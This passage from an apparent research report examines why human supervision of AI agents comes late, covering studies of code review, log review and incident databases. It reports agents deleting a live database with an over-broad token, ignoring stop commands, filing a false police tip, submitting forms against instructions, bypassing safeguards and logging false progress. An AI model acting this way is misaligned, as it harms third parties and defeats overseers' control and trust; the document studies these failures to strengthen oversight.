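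Researchers would also need to record three timestamps for each failure: when the first sign of trouble appeared, when the user interrupted, and when the failure took effect. People who monitor actively would probably interrupt soon after the first sign, often before any damage, while people who react late would probably interrupt mainly after an error message or a broken result. Even User A's seven interruptions would prevent little if they all came after the damage. Ideally, researchers would follow the same people as they gained experience and compare similar tasks.

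Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some support to both readings. In about 400,000 sessions, a prompt from a user with expert knowledge of the task typically led to 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, 15% of the experts' sessions and 4% of the novices' ended in verified success. Experts therefore leave the agent alone for longer and are better at rescuing a run already in trouble, which is different from preventing the trouble. The expertise ratings also took into account whether the user tended to correct the agent, so some link between expertise and successful correction was likely from the outset.

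*AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, reports that more than 80% of long-running turns had little supervision. That may be sensible if the work is easy to check later, but it leaves few chances to catch a failure midway.

### Deciding when to take back control

Errors that have already occurred may help a supervisor who cannot watch everything decide when to pay closer attention. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to read a script from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later, the agent reported that a setup step was missing, although it had inspected code that contained the step. The paper calls the first error an action incident and the second a state incident, meaning a false picture of the project or its surroundings. An agent that relies on its own false statements may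 make further errors.

Yan and colleagues represent this with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. In simplified form,

incident rate = baseline + (1 − checking effort) × fading effect of past incidents.

Suppose the baseline rate is one incident an hour, and each incident raises the rate by two an hour, an increase that halves every ten minutes. Just after an incident, the rate is three an hour. If nothing else goes wrong, it falls to two after ten minutes and 1.25 after half an hour. A supervisor who checks at half the maximum effort (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) reduces the rate just after the incident from three to two. Even maximum effort cannot bring the rate below the baseline.

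In the model, either the agent works alone or a person directs the work with the agent's help. The person decides how much to check and how urgently to take control or hand it back. Human work, checking and each change of control carry penalties, which the person weighs against project quality and the risk of incidents. Yan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to find a good policy in a simulation. Under that policy, the person tended to take control after incidents and return it to the agent after a quiet period.

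This policy scored better than leaving either the agent or the person in charge throughout. Without a memory of when incidents had happened, a policy that started with the person in charge scored worse than leaving the person in charge throughout. The best division of work depended heavily on the assumed risks and costs. In runs that started under the agent's control, the person was in charge 0.9% of the time when the effect of past incidents was half its standard strength, 46% at the standard strength, and 74% at one and a half times that strength. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 0.75 to 1.25 times the standard level cut the person's share of the time from 76% to 14%. These figures come from the simulation, so a real supervisor would need to measure the risks and costs of the work before using them as a guide.

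Yan and colleagues also used records of real agents to test whether earlier incidents help to forecast later ones. They compared forecasts with and without the incident history on sessions they had not used to fit them. One set of records came from coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub and included 78 test sessions with 52 incidents. Adding the history improved the timing forecast by 10.0 units of log likelihood (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), a measure of how well a forecast fits what happened. If this is the total for all 52 incidents, the history made the observed record about 1.2 times as likely per incident. In the second set, with 9,017 decisions and 270 failures, the history improved the forecasts by 4.2 units per 1,000 decisions.

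Earlier incidents therefore seem to be of some use in predicting the next failure, but not enough to show exactly when it will come. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. The GitHub test had few incidents, the labels were provisional, and they had tried other versions of the analysis before choosing this one.

The result also does not show that one error caused the next. Some sessions may be harder and produce more errors throughout. An early error would then be a useful warning, but, contrary to the model's assumption, correcting it would not make later errors less likely. Yan and colleagues cite some direct evidence of a causal effect from an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, in which adding mistakes to a language model's earlier steps made its later steps less accurate. The effect did not appear in the models that reasoned at length before answering, so it may be weaker in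 many current agents.

If incidents do cluster, the drivers who relaxed as soon as the swerving stopped relaxed too early. A supervisor could apply this idea without any mathematics by checking more closely for a while after each error, even if the agent seems to have recovered. Grigorev's first stopped run would have been a reason to watch the next steps more closely, including when the agent unpacked the old archive.

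Supervision is easier in the model than in practice for two reasons. People who take control in the model incur a fixed penalty but can immediately direct the work well, whereas Bainbridge's operators needed time to learn what the process was doing. The model also assumes that the supervisor learns of every incident as soon as it happens. In the GitHub example, someone busy with other work might notice the attempt to read the script because it failed, but the false report about the missing setup step would look like any other statement from the agent until someone checked it against the code.

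## Checking finished work

A supervisor who missed an error during a run may still find it by reviewing the finished work. The work has stopped changing by then, so the reviewer can read it slowly, test it and compare it with the instructions. But *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues as showing that developers rely on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of a full review.

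A silent defect is harder to notice than a crash because it passes the visible checks and gives no outward sign. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people find these defects in code that an agent has just written. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 defects, or 39%.

### The silent-defect experiment

The 36 participants all knew at least basic Python, and each completed six short programming tasks. In each task, they asked a coding agent to write one function, and the agent put its code straight into their file. They could read and change the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before handing in the function, they had to run it through automatic checks whose contents they could not see, and it had to pass. The instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality, so passing did not guarantee that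 the code met every requirement.

Participants did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task and had a silent defect in another. In the third, it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. The researchers had planted these errors, a method called seeding faults, so they knew what each participant had to find. The order of the tasks varied between participants.

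People resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions did, which probably taught some of them that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. One participant, surprised by a failure, suspected "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. Developers seldom learn so quickly what they missed, so the first round may be closer to everyday work. But nothing was at stake, and another participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that a serious one would have deserved more checking.

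Participants also rated their confidence that the finished code met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for defects they had resolved and 4.12 for those they had missed, and the gap was not much larger in the second round. A developer who asked for a second opinion only when unsure would therefore have released most of the faulty code.

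### One defect, from output to test

In the Billing task, the function had to work out how much each club member owed. An approved charge adds to the total, a refund reduces it, and a cancelled charge has no effect. The agent's code treated refunds like cancellations, so it ignored them. The code ran without errors and passed the automatic checks.

The table uses invented amounts to show what three tests would have revealed.

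| Test | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Approved charge of $50, cancelled charge of $20 | $50 | $50 |
| Approved charge of $50, refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

The test with the cancelled charge covers a real requirement, but the faulty code passes it. Only the test with the refund exposes the defect. A participant who ran that test still had to notice that $50 was the wrong answer, change the code to subtract refunds, and test it again. A participant could also have found the mistake by reading the code carefully.

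Nine of 12 participants resolved the Billing defect, the best result for any task. Only one of 12 resolved the defect in Conflicts, a task where the function had to merge overlapping classes in the same room. The agent's code also merged back-to-back classes, such as one from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11, because one comparison used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". To expose the defect, a participant had to test a class that began exactly when another ended. People spent longer on Conflicts than on Billing, an average of 8.7 minutes compared with 6.1, and their confidence still averaged 4.1. Because results varied so much between tasks, the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

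### Busy with the wrong evidence

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the required checks instead of simply accepting the pass, such as running the code again or questioning the agent. Dissanayake and colleagues used the logs and recordings to trace how far each person got. The table shows where checking failed in the 43 misses.

| What the participant did | Misses |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
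| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the given example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

More than half of the misses followed general checks that were unlikely to expose the defect. One participant copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases (unusual inputs that a program may get wrong). Another asked the agent to write tests and then ran them. An agent that has misunderstood a requirement may write tests with the same misunderstanding, so this check works only if the person can tell what the tests leave out. By contrast, a third participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried an input that did, and found the defect.

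The improvement in the second round seems to have come from better checks. Participants did extra checking in about 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Repairing the code probably accounts for part of the difference. They also spent 62% of their time not typing when they resolved the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. An employer who judged reviewers by their visible activity could therefore favour those who miss more defects.

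Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they accepted its work without much checking. Some did so deliberately, to save time on unimportant tasks. One said they checked at first but stopped once the AI seemed to be doing a good job. Others realised only afterwards how little they had checked, and one said that when very busy they "might not even realize" it. Advice to check more would do little for people who already believe they have checked enough.

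### Judging checks that an AI wrote

Some researchers have proposed that developers review short AI-written statements of what the code should do, instead of all the code. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether programmers can tell when such a statement is wrong. The statements were assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a result breaks a rule. Eighty-six Python programmers each saw ten functions, each with an assertion, and judged whether the assertion described the function's behaviour correctly. About half of the assertions were incorrect.

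They accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but recognised only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. This means a hit rate of 0.490 and a false alarm rate of 0.261, so

d′ = z(0.490) − z(0.261) = −0.03 + 0.64 ≈ 0.6.

If one assertion in ten were wrong, programmers with these rates would flag about 28% of all assertions, and only 17% of their warnings would be right. The programmers' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

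The worst result was for a function that returns the items two lists have in common, each only once. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the correct answer is a single 1. The faulty assertion required 1 twice, so correct code would have failed it. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it recognised the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. As with the Conflicts defect, programmers had to think of an unusual input to notice the error.

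Explanations in plain English did not help overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with none. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. But the researchers chose assertions with plausible errors, which people would still have to catch even if they became rare.

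### After a visible failure

One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues recalled an AI citing an article that did not exist. The failure "snapped me out of it", they said, and reminded them to verify things. The experiment therefore also tested whether an obvious failure made participants more careful with later work. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the defect came in the next task, and 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between.

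A visible failure may make people more careful until the next success reassures them. Drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' simulator similarly relaxed as soon as the car stopped swerving. But the 11 cases came from only six people and the 24 from 12, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The groups also had only two of the six tasks in common. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but with so few shared tasks, they had little data to base the adjustment on.

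The result of 1 in 11 is also lower than fading caution would explain. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so if they had merely returned to their normal level of care after a correct task, they should have resolved about four of the 11. A success that follows a failure might make people less careful than they were at first, but with six people, chance is at least as good an explanation. Overall, participants resolved about the same share of silent defects after a visible failure as before one.

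### Python skill and experience with agents

Participants who rated themselves as better at Python resolved more silent defects: 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough, though a trend this strong would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.041). The less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. An agent lets them produce code they could not have written and may be unable to judge.

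People who often gave AI agents long tasks were not detectably more thorough or successful than people who seldom did. This may be because ordinary use teaches people little about silent defects, since they only find out which ones they missed if something later goes wrong.

Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that Python skill or programming experience helped people judge assertions. The results may differ from those of the silent-defect experiment because resolving a silent defect required participants to think of a test and repair the code, while judging an assertion meant assessing only one line. But the silent-defect experiment had so few beginners and experts that its trend could also overestimate the benefit of expertise.

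### Reviewing what an agent did on the web

When an agent has searched the web, the reviewer usually has an answer and a record of the agent's steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people review such records in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent operates a browser. Its three studies had 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company.

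In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The answer was wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of these participants noticed. In another task, the agent recorded in its log that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two. Participants found the records long and repetitive, and some who had doubts decided not to look further.

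The second study tested three kinds of summary, though participants could still consult the full record. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent looked up a ticket price, which is a reasonable step, but not whether it read the right price.

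For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants reviewed four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
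| Correct answers rejected (of 24) | 2 | 0 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people recognise wrong answers about 40 seconds sooner, but it did not help them recognise more. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because nobody rejected a correct answer. People who missed an error became more confident. The display put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent had met according to its own record, so the mark was wrong whenever the record was. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these marks may have raised confidence.

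With so few participants, the true effect on confidence could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large, and the study could have missed a moderate increase or decrease in accuracy from the new display. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could use a browser, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they would not go to that much trouble in everyday life, so they might catch fewer errors at work.

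### Experts who see the AI's answer first

A reviewer usually sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, tested how this affects nurses' judgment (*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, AI Frontiers, 2025). They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review ten historical intensive-care cases and rate how worried they were about the patient. Participants had no AI help on some cases. On others, they saw the AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, its notes on the patient's data, or both.

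Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the estimates were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The researchers measured these changes against how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases on their own. Suppose nurses without AI rated emergencies 7 on average and other patients 3, a difference of 4 points. On a simple reading of the measure, a 100% loss would remove the difference, and a 120% loss would leave emergencies rated 0.8 points lower than other patients.

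Participants had handled some of these cases easily without AI, so they knew enough to reject the misleading estimates. Morey and colleagues argue that seeing the estimate changed how participants thought about the patient. They do not think participants were lazy or had knowingly left the decision to the AI. The notes did little to correct the estimate's influence. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), performance collapsed even when the accompanying data did not support the AI's estimate, which appeared as a solid red bar.

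Almost all the participants were students, mostly undergraduates, so the experiment is better evidence about nurses in training than about experienced ones. Morey and colleagues had also found the same pattern in smaller studies of other high-risk settings, mostly with 20 to 30 people: performance improved when the AI was right and worsened when it was wrong. They write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. The losses of 96% to 120% are for the most misleading estimates, so they are worst cases, not the average effect of using the AI.

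Qualified doctors also miss errors in finished drafts. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-written replies to patients, four of which contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal with these errors adequately, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged. In at least a fifth of cases, then, a doctor edited a faulty draft without properly correcting the error. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

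### When review finds the errors

Late review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology for medical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. People who check a transcript can compare it with what the speaker said. The doctors in Biro's simulation were at a disadvantage because they had to work out what a correct reply to the patient would contain before they could check the draft.

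The programmers studied by Kaufman and colleagues also did better when they could compare an assertion with the written description of the function. Ten more programmers thought aloud while judging assertions for five of the functions. With the easier assertions, they could usually match each part against the description and see that a requirement was missing. "We are missing the requirement that they are all integers," one of them said. Those who relied on a feeling that the assertion looked right were wrong in seven of 12 cases.

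Omissions are harder to find when nothing in front of the reviewer mentions the missing item. *For the record* gives this as one reason significant errors remain in medical notes after review. In the Billing task, the agent's code left out refunds, but the instructions mentioned them, so participants could test each requirement in turn. This may be why most of them found the defect. In the Conflicts task, participants also had to think of the case where two classes meet at exactly the same time, and only one participant resolved the defect.

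## Why supervision tends to come after the failure

Poor prediction is one possible reason people catch an AI system's failures late. Kandul and colleagues open their report on the lander experiment by claiming that a person who can't predict a malfunction will struggle to intervene in time. The experiment did not test this claim, because the students could only predict how landings would end, not intervene in them. The best argument for the claim comes from comparing the effort a check takes with the losses it prevents.

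### When an early check pays

Checking a run before it can do damage is worthwhile when

p × h × L > c.

A check saves p × h × L on average, where p is the chance that the run will fail, h is the chance that the check finds the failure if there is one, and L is the loss avoided by finding it early. The check costs c whether or not it finds a failure. Suppose a check takes $10 worth of the supervisor's time and finds half of all failures, and each failure found early saves $300. If 5% of runs fail, the average check saves 0.05 × 0.5 × $300 = $7.50, which is less than the $10 it costs.

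With these figures, checking a run is worth the cost only if its chance of failure is above $10 / (0.5 × $300), or about 6.7%. Someone who can't tell risky runs from safe ones has to treat every run as having a 5% chance of failure, so they can only check all the runs or none, and checking none is cheaper.

The table applies these figures to 1,000 runs, 50 of which fail. Two rows use the students' rates from the lander experiment. For the AI's landings, the students had a hit rate of 54.2% and a false alarm rate of 38.4%. A supervisor with the same rates would flag about 27 of the 50 failures and about 365 of the 950 good runs.

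| Which runs the supervisor checks | Runs checked | Failures among them | Cost of checks | Loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | $10,000 | $7,500 | −$2,500 |
| Those flagged at the students' rates for the AI | 392 | 27 | $3,920 | $4,050 | $130 |
| Those flagged at the students' rates for the human pilot | 320 | 33 | $3,200 | $4,950 | $1,750 |
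| Only those that will fail | 50 | 50 | $500 | $7,500 | $7,000 |

A supervisor who predicted failures as well as the students predicted the AI's would gain almost nothing by checking early. About 6.9% of the flagged runs would fail, and a check pays for itself only if more than 6.7% do. If each check cost $11 instead of $10, the supervisor would do better to check nothing.

This is only an illustration, because the students' rates might differ if failures were this rare. The table also leaves out the time spent deciding which runs to flag.

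The same reasoning explains why a supervisor might still check after a failure. Once a website has gone down, the chance that something failed is close to 100%, and the fault is usually easier to find. Even if the supervisor can now save only $30 of the $300, a $10 check is worthwhile. Waiting also avoids the cost of checking the runs that succeed. But a defect with no visible effects gives the supervisor no new reason to check, so it may remain until it harms someone.

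Poor prediction is a weaker explanation for late supervision when the stakes are high. If a failure could destroy a database worth $100,000, a check would save an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $2,500. The supervisor should then check every run, even if they can't tell which ones are risky. Skipping the check would make sense only if the chance of failure were below 1 in 5,000.

People do skip such checks, perhaps because they believe the chance is that low. Grigorev was confident that the agent would not touch the live platform. He underestimated the chance of failure, which is a different problem from being unable to tell which runs are riskier. A record of how often agents damage live systems could correct his underestimate, but people who can't tell which runs are riskier need warnings about particular runs.

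### Other causes of late supervision

Some actions are too fast for a person to stop. Tsamados and colleagues argue that systems built on large general-purpose models process too much data too quickly for any human operator to monitor and correct them in time. A good forecast can still help, but only if it comes before the action starts.

Supervisors may also be unable to see what the agent is doing. Mitchell and colleagues describe a long, rapid stream of reasoning, tool calls and plans, spread across components that can change or disappear. Showing all of it would strain people's limited attention. An agent's user has to approve actions, judge their accuracy and think through the consequences while trying to do their own work. In the inequality, these demands raise c, the effort a check takes. Tiredness can also lower h, the chance that the check finds anything.

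Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's point about loss of skill to AI agents. Their main argument is that people who leave the work to an agent get less practice and become worse at judging it. Some may never learn the task well enough to take over. Tsamados and colleagues describe how this can become a cycle in organisations. When operators fail to intervene effectively, managers may respond with more automation, which gives the operators even less practice.

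Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that weak supervision could affect the agents. If developers train an agent on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage close reading. They do not show that this has happened.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people judge a search engine's results but must authorise an agent's actions, which is more demanding. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that skills will keep declining. Some of their evidence is also indirect. For example, early research found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it did not measure whether anyone became slower to stop an agent.

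Finally, supervision may come late because the supervisor's job is to correct errors. Tsamados and colleagues argue that supervisory control covers only interventions "to correct the system when something goes wrong", which they call negative control. They prefer positive control, in which people and AI systems work as a team and the person helps to shape what the system does throughout. On this view, even a supervisor who could forecast failures very well would act late if their only task were to respond to faults.

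The argument that supervision comes after the failure is too broad. Sheridan's account of supervisory control begins with planning the task and instructing the computer, before any error occurs. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, so many of them shape the work before it starts. A correction can also come before any harm, as when Grigorev stopped his first run. The argument fits better where an organisation lets someone monitor and stop the system but gives them no say in what it should do.

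### Telling the causes apart

Each cause leads to a different prediction about what would make people intervene earlier.

| If the main cause is | This should help most | This should help little |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prediction | Accurate warnings about which runs will fail | More time to act, without any warning |
| Speed | A delay before actions take effect | Warnings that appear only as the action starts |
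| Poor visibility | A clear display of actions and their effects | More time with the same display |
| Limited attention | Fewer or quicker checks | More information to read |
| Loss of skill | Regular practice without the agent | A delay the supervisor doesn't know how to use |
| A corrective role | A part in earlier decisions | Better forecasts alone |

Experiments support more than one of these causes. The drivers who hit an object while looking at it had seen it in time, but nearly all of them had expected the car to act, which points to poor prediction. When people in the flight simulator had nothing else to do, they caught the faults that the automatic routine missed, which points to limited attention. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new users, which fits less well with loss of skill. But that finding doesn't show how early they interrupt, and a few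 months of use may be too short for skills to fade.

The causes can also reinforce each other. People with little attention to spare need good predictions most, because they can use them to decide where to direct it. Late supervision may also lead to poor prediction. Someone who sees only finished work never learns what a run looks like shortly before it fails, so they have little basis for predicting the next failure. A link between poor prediction and late supervision would therefore not show which one caused the other.

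Supervision may come late because failures are hard to predict or because AI systems act too quickly for people to intervene. An experiment could separate these causes by giving some supervisors accurate warnings, others a delay before each action takes effect, others both, and the rest neither. If warnings helped only with a delay, both causes would matter.

### What 695 incidents show

Reports of real incidents give some idea of how these causes operate outside experiments. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 cases from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched 3,754 records by product name, tag and title words, and found 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They then read the news reports behind each candidate and excluded 255, for example because the system was not an agent or had caused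 no actual harm. Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include chatbots and voice assistants.

Two researchers developed 12 categories of failure from the incidents, and one incident could belong to several. They also classified each incident by autonomy. At low autonomy, the user took part in each step. At high autonomy, the agent led the work, and the user only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed the results. They independently coded 139 of the incidents and agreed closely, especially on autonomy.

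These five categories bear most directly on late supervision:

| Category | Meaning | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices the error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it before it takes effect | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop the agent or take over, but does not regain control | 25 | 17 | 42 |
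| No effective repair | The people affected cannot undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| Limited visibility | The user cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do | 19 | 19 | 38 |

An undetected failure can spread widely. A coding agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and let unauthorized ones in. More than 170 applications went online with the flaw before anyone noticed, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

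In other cases, people noticed the failure but couldn't stop it. A director of alignment at Meta saw an agent start to delete her email in bulk and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it kept going. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. A better forecast might have persuaded her not to give the agent access to her inbox, but once the deletion had started, she needed a stop command that worked.

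Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe publicly documented failures and do not show how common each kind is in practice. News coverage may favour severe cases and consumer products. The team also checked 280 of the records its search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the analysis, which suggests that the search missed more than 200 relevant incidents in all.

The figure of 54 out of 60 therefore does not show how much autonomy raises the risk of a late intervention. It also follows partly from the definitions, because high autonomy means the user takes part less often and so has fewer chances to step in. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems.

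The incident collections have another limitation as evidence that supervision tends to come late, because when a supervisor stops an agent before it does any harm, there is usually no incident to report. Supervisors who prevented 99% of failures would appear in such a collection only through the 1% they missed.

The records also don't include what the supervisors expected beforehand, so we can't tell from them whether poor prediction was the cause. Wang and colleagues put more weight on how people set up an agent, particularly how much it does between the points where a person is involved. They recommend that incident reports record the level of autonomy, the number of actions since the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint, and whether anyone could undo the result. Adding any forecast the supervisor made would help test the causal claim.

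### The nine-second deletion

The loss of PocketOS's database in April 2026 shows how speed and a lack of knowledge can combine. The company's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's computer. It used the token to delete the live database through Railway, the company's cloud provider. According to Wang and colleagues, the token was meant for managing web domains but also let the agent delete live data.

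Railway published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offered narrower tokens, but the one the agent used covered everything in the account, and the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Deletions made on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but the agent sent its command directly to Railway's programming interface, where deletion was immediate and had no undo. The command also made the backups appear to be gone. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, but Railway eventually recovered the data.

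Those nine seconds were too short for a useful human response. Before then, someone could have prevented the deletion without foreseeing it, if they had known that the token allowed it and replaced the token with one that had narrower permissions. As in Grigorev's case, knowing what the agent could do would have been more useful than a general sense of how reliable it was.

Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour undo period to deletions made through the programming interface. If this had been in place in April, PocketOS could have discovered the deletion just as late and still reversed it. The undo period would not have helped anyone predict what the agent would do, and the service would still have been down until someone restored the database.

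### The false police tip

A false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for much longer, although the action was simple. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it made up tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

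Anthropic found the submission on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Until then, the police had not known about the tip, which had gone to spam and never reached investigators. The department still called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic disclosed the case publicly the same week.

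The failure to prevent the tip and the failure to find it probably had different causes. Anthropic's instructions ruled out buying things, logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details and sending anything that could do damage, but they did not forbid filling in and sending forms in general. Whoever wrote them had foreseen several kinds of harm but apparently not this one, so poor prediction helps explain why the model could send the tip.

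The lack of a prompt and effective check on what the model had done explains the 72-day delay better than poor prediction does. A daily review of every form the model had submitted could have found the tip by July 19, even if nobody had expected a false police report. Speed is also a poor explanation, because ten weeks was enough time to read a form.

Telling an AI system to avoid a foreseen risk does not always prevent the failure. In another test that Search Engine Journal describes, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. Preventing this would have required a technical block or a practice copy of the website.

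The volume of material can also delay discovery. In August 2026, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had been involved in a cybersecurity incident in January. An earlier review had missed the relevant set of transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. One person spending a minute on each of the 481 million would need about 4,000 years of full-time work, so people can supervise at this scale only if software first selects what they review.

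Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that Anthropic later tested automatic blocking tools on the cases in its October report, and the tools stopped all of them. A late review can therefore lead to earlier checks. But Anthropic already knew about these cases, so the result is weak evidence that the tools would stop a new kind of failure.

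### When late review is enough

Late supervision is not always a mistake. What matters is how much worse it is to find a failure late than to find it early. If D is this extra loss, and both checks are equally good at finding failures, late review is the better choice when

p × h × D < extra cost of checking early.

Suppose an agent rearranges a report and keeps the original. One run in 20 goes wrong, and finding the mistake at the end wastes five more minutes than finding it midway. Even a perfect early check would save an average of only 15 seconds per run, so watching the agent would take more of the supervisor's time than it saved. If the agent were emailing the report to 10,000 customers, finding a mistake late would do much more harm, because nobody could take the emails back.

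Late review is therefore most reasonable when the supervisor can reverse the action in practice, little is at stake, and the check comes soon afterwards. In one case from Wang and colleagues' collection, Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted a whole drive partition while clearing a project's cache. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. A backup also gives little protection if the agent can delete it, as Grigorev discovered.

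The stakes include losses to other people. Another agent in the collection removed a stranger from a waiting list while exploring a gym's booking system, and could not restore the stranger's place when the user asked it to. The Philadelphia police had no part in Anthropic's test, but a false tip could have wasted their investigators' time. A supervisor who counts only their own losses will set L too low in the inequality and check too little.

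Small errors can become expensive if nobody checks promptly. Suppose an agent makes the same $2 billing mistake in each of 1,000 runs a day. A review the next morning would limit the loss to about $2,000, while a review after 72 days would find a loss of $144,000. The check also has to happen while the action can still be undone. With Railway's 48-hour limit, a weekly review could easily be too late to reverse a deletion that nobody noticed at the time.

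Many runs include both reversible and irreversible actions. A supervisor can wait until the end to review an agent's edits to a saved document, but still insist on giving approval before the agent emails it out.

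## Ways to improve prediction and bring supervision forward

If supervisors act late because they can't predict failures, telling them where a system fails should help them act sooner. Researchers have tested several ways to do this. Other remedies change what supervisors have to decide or how organisations arrange the work, but many of these are still proposals.

### Telling people where a system fails

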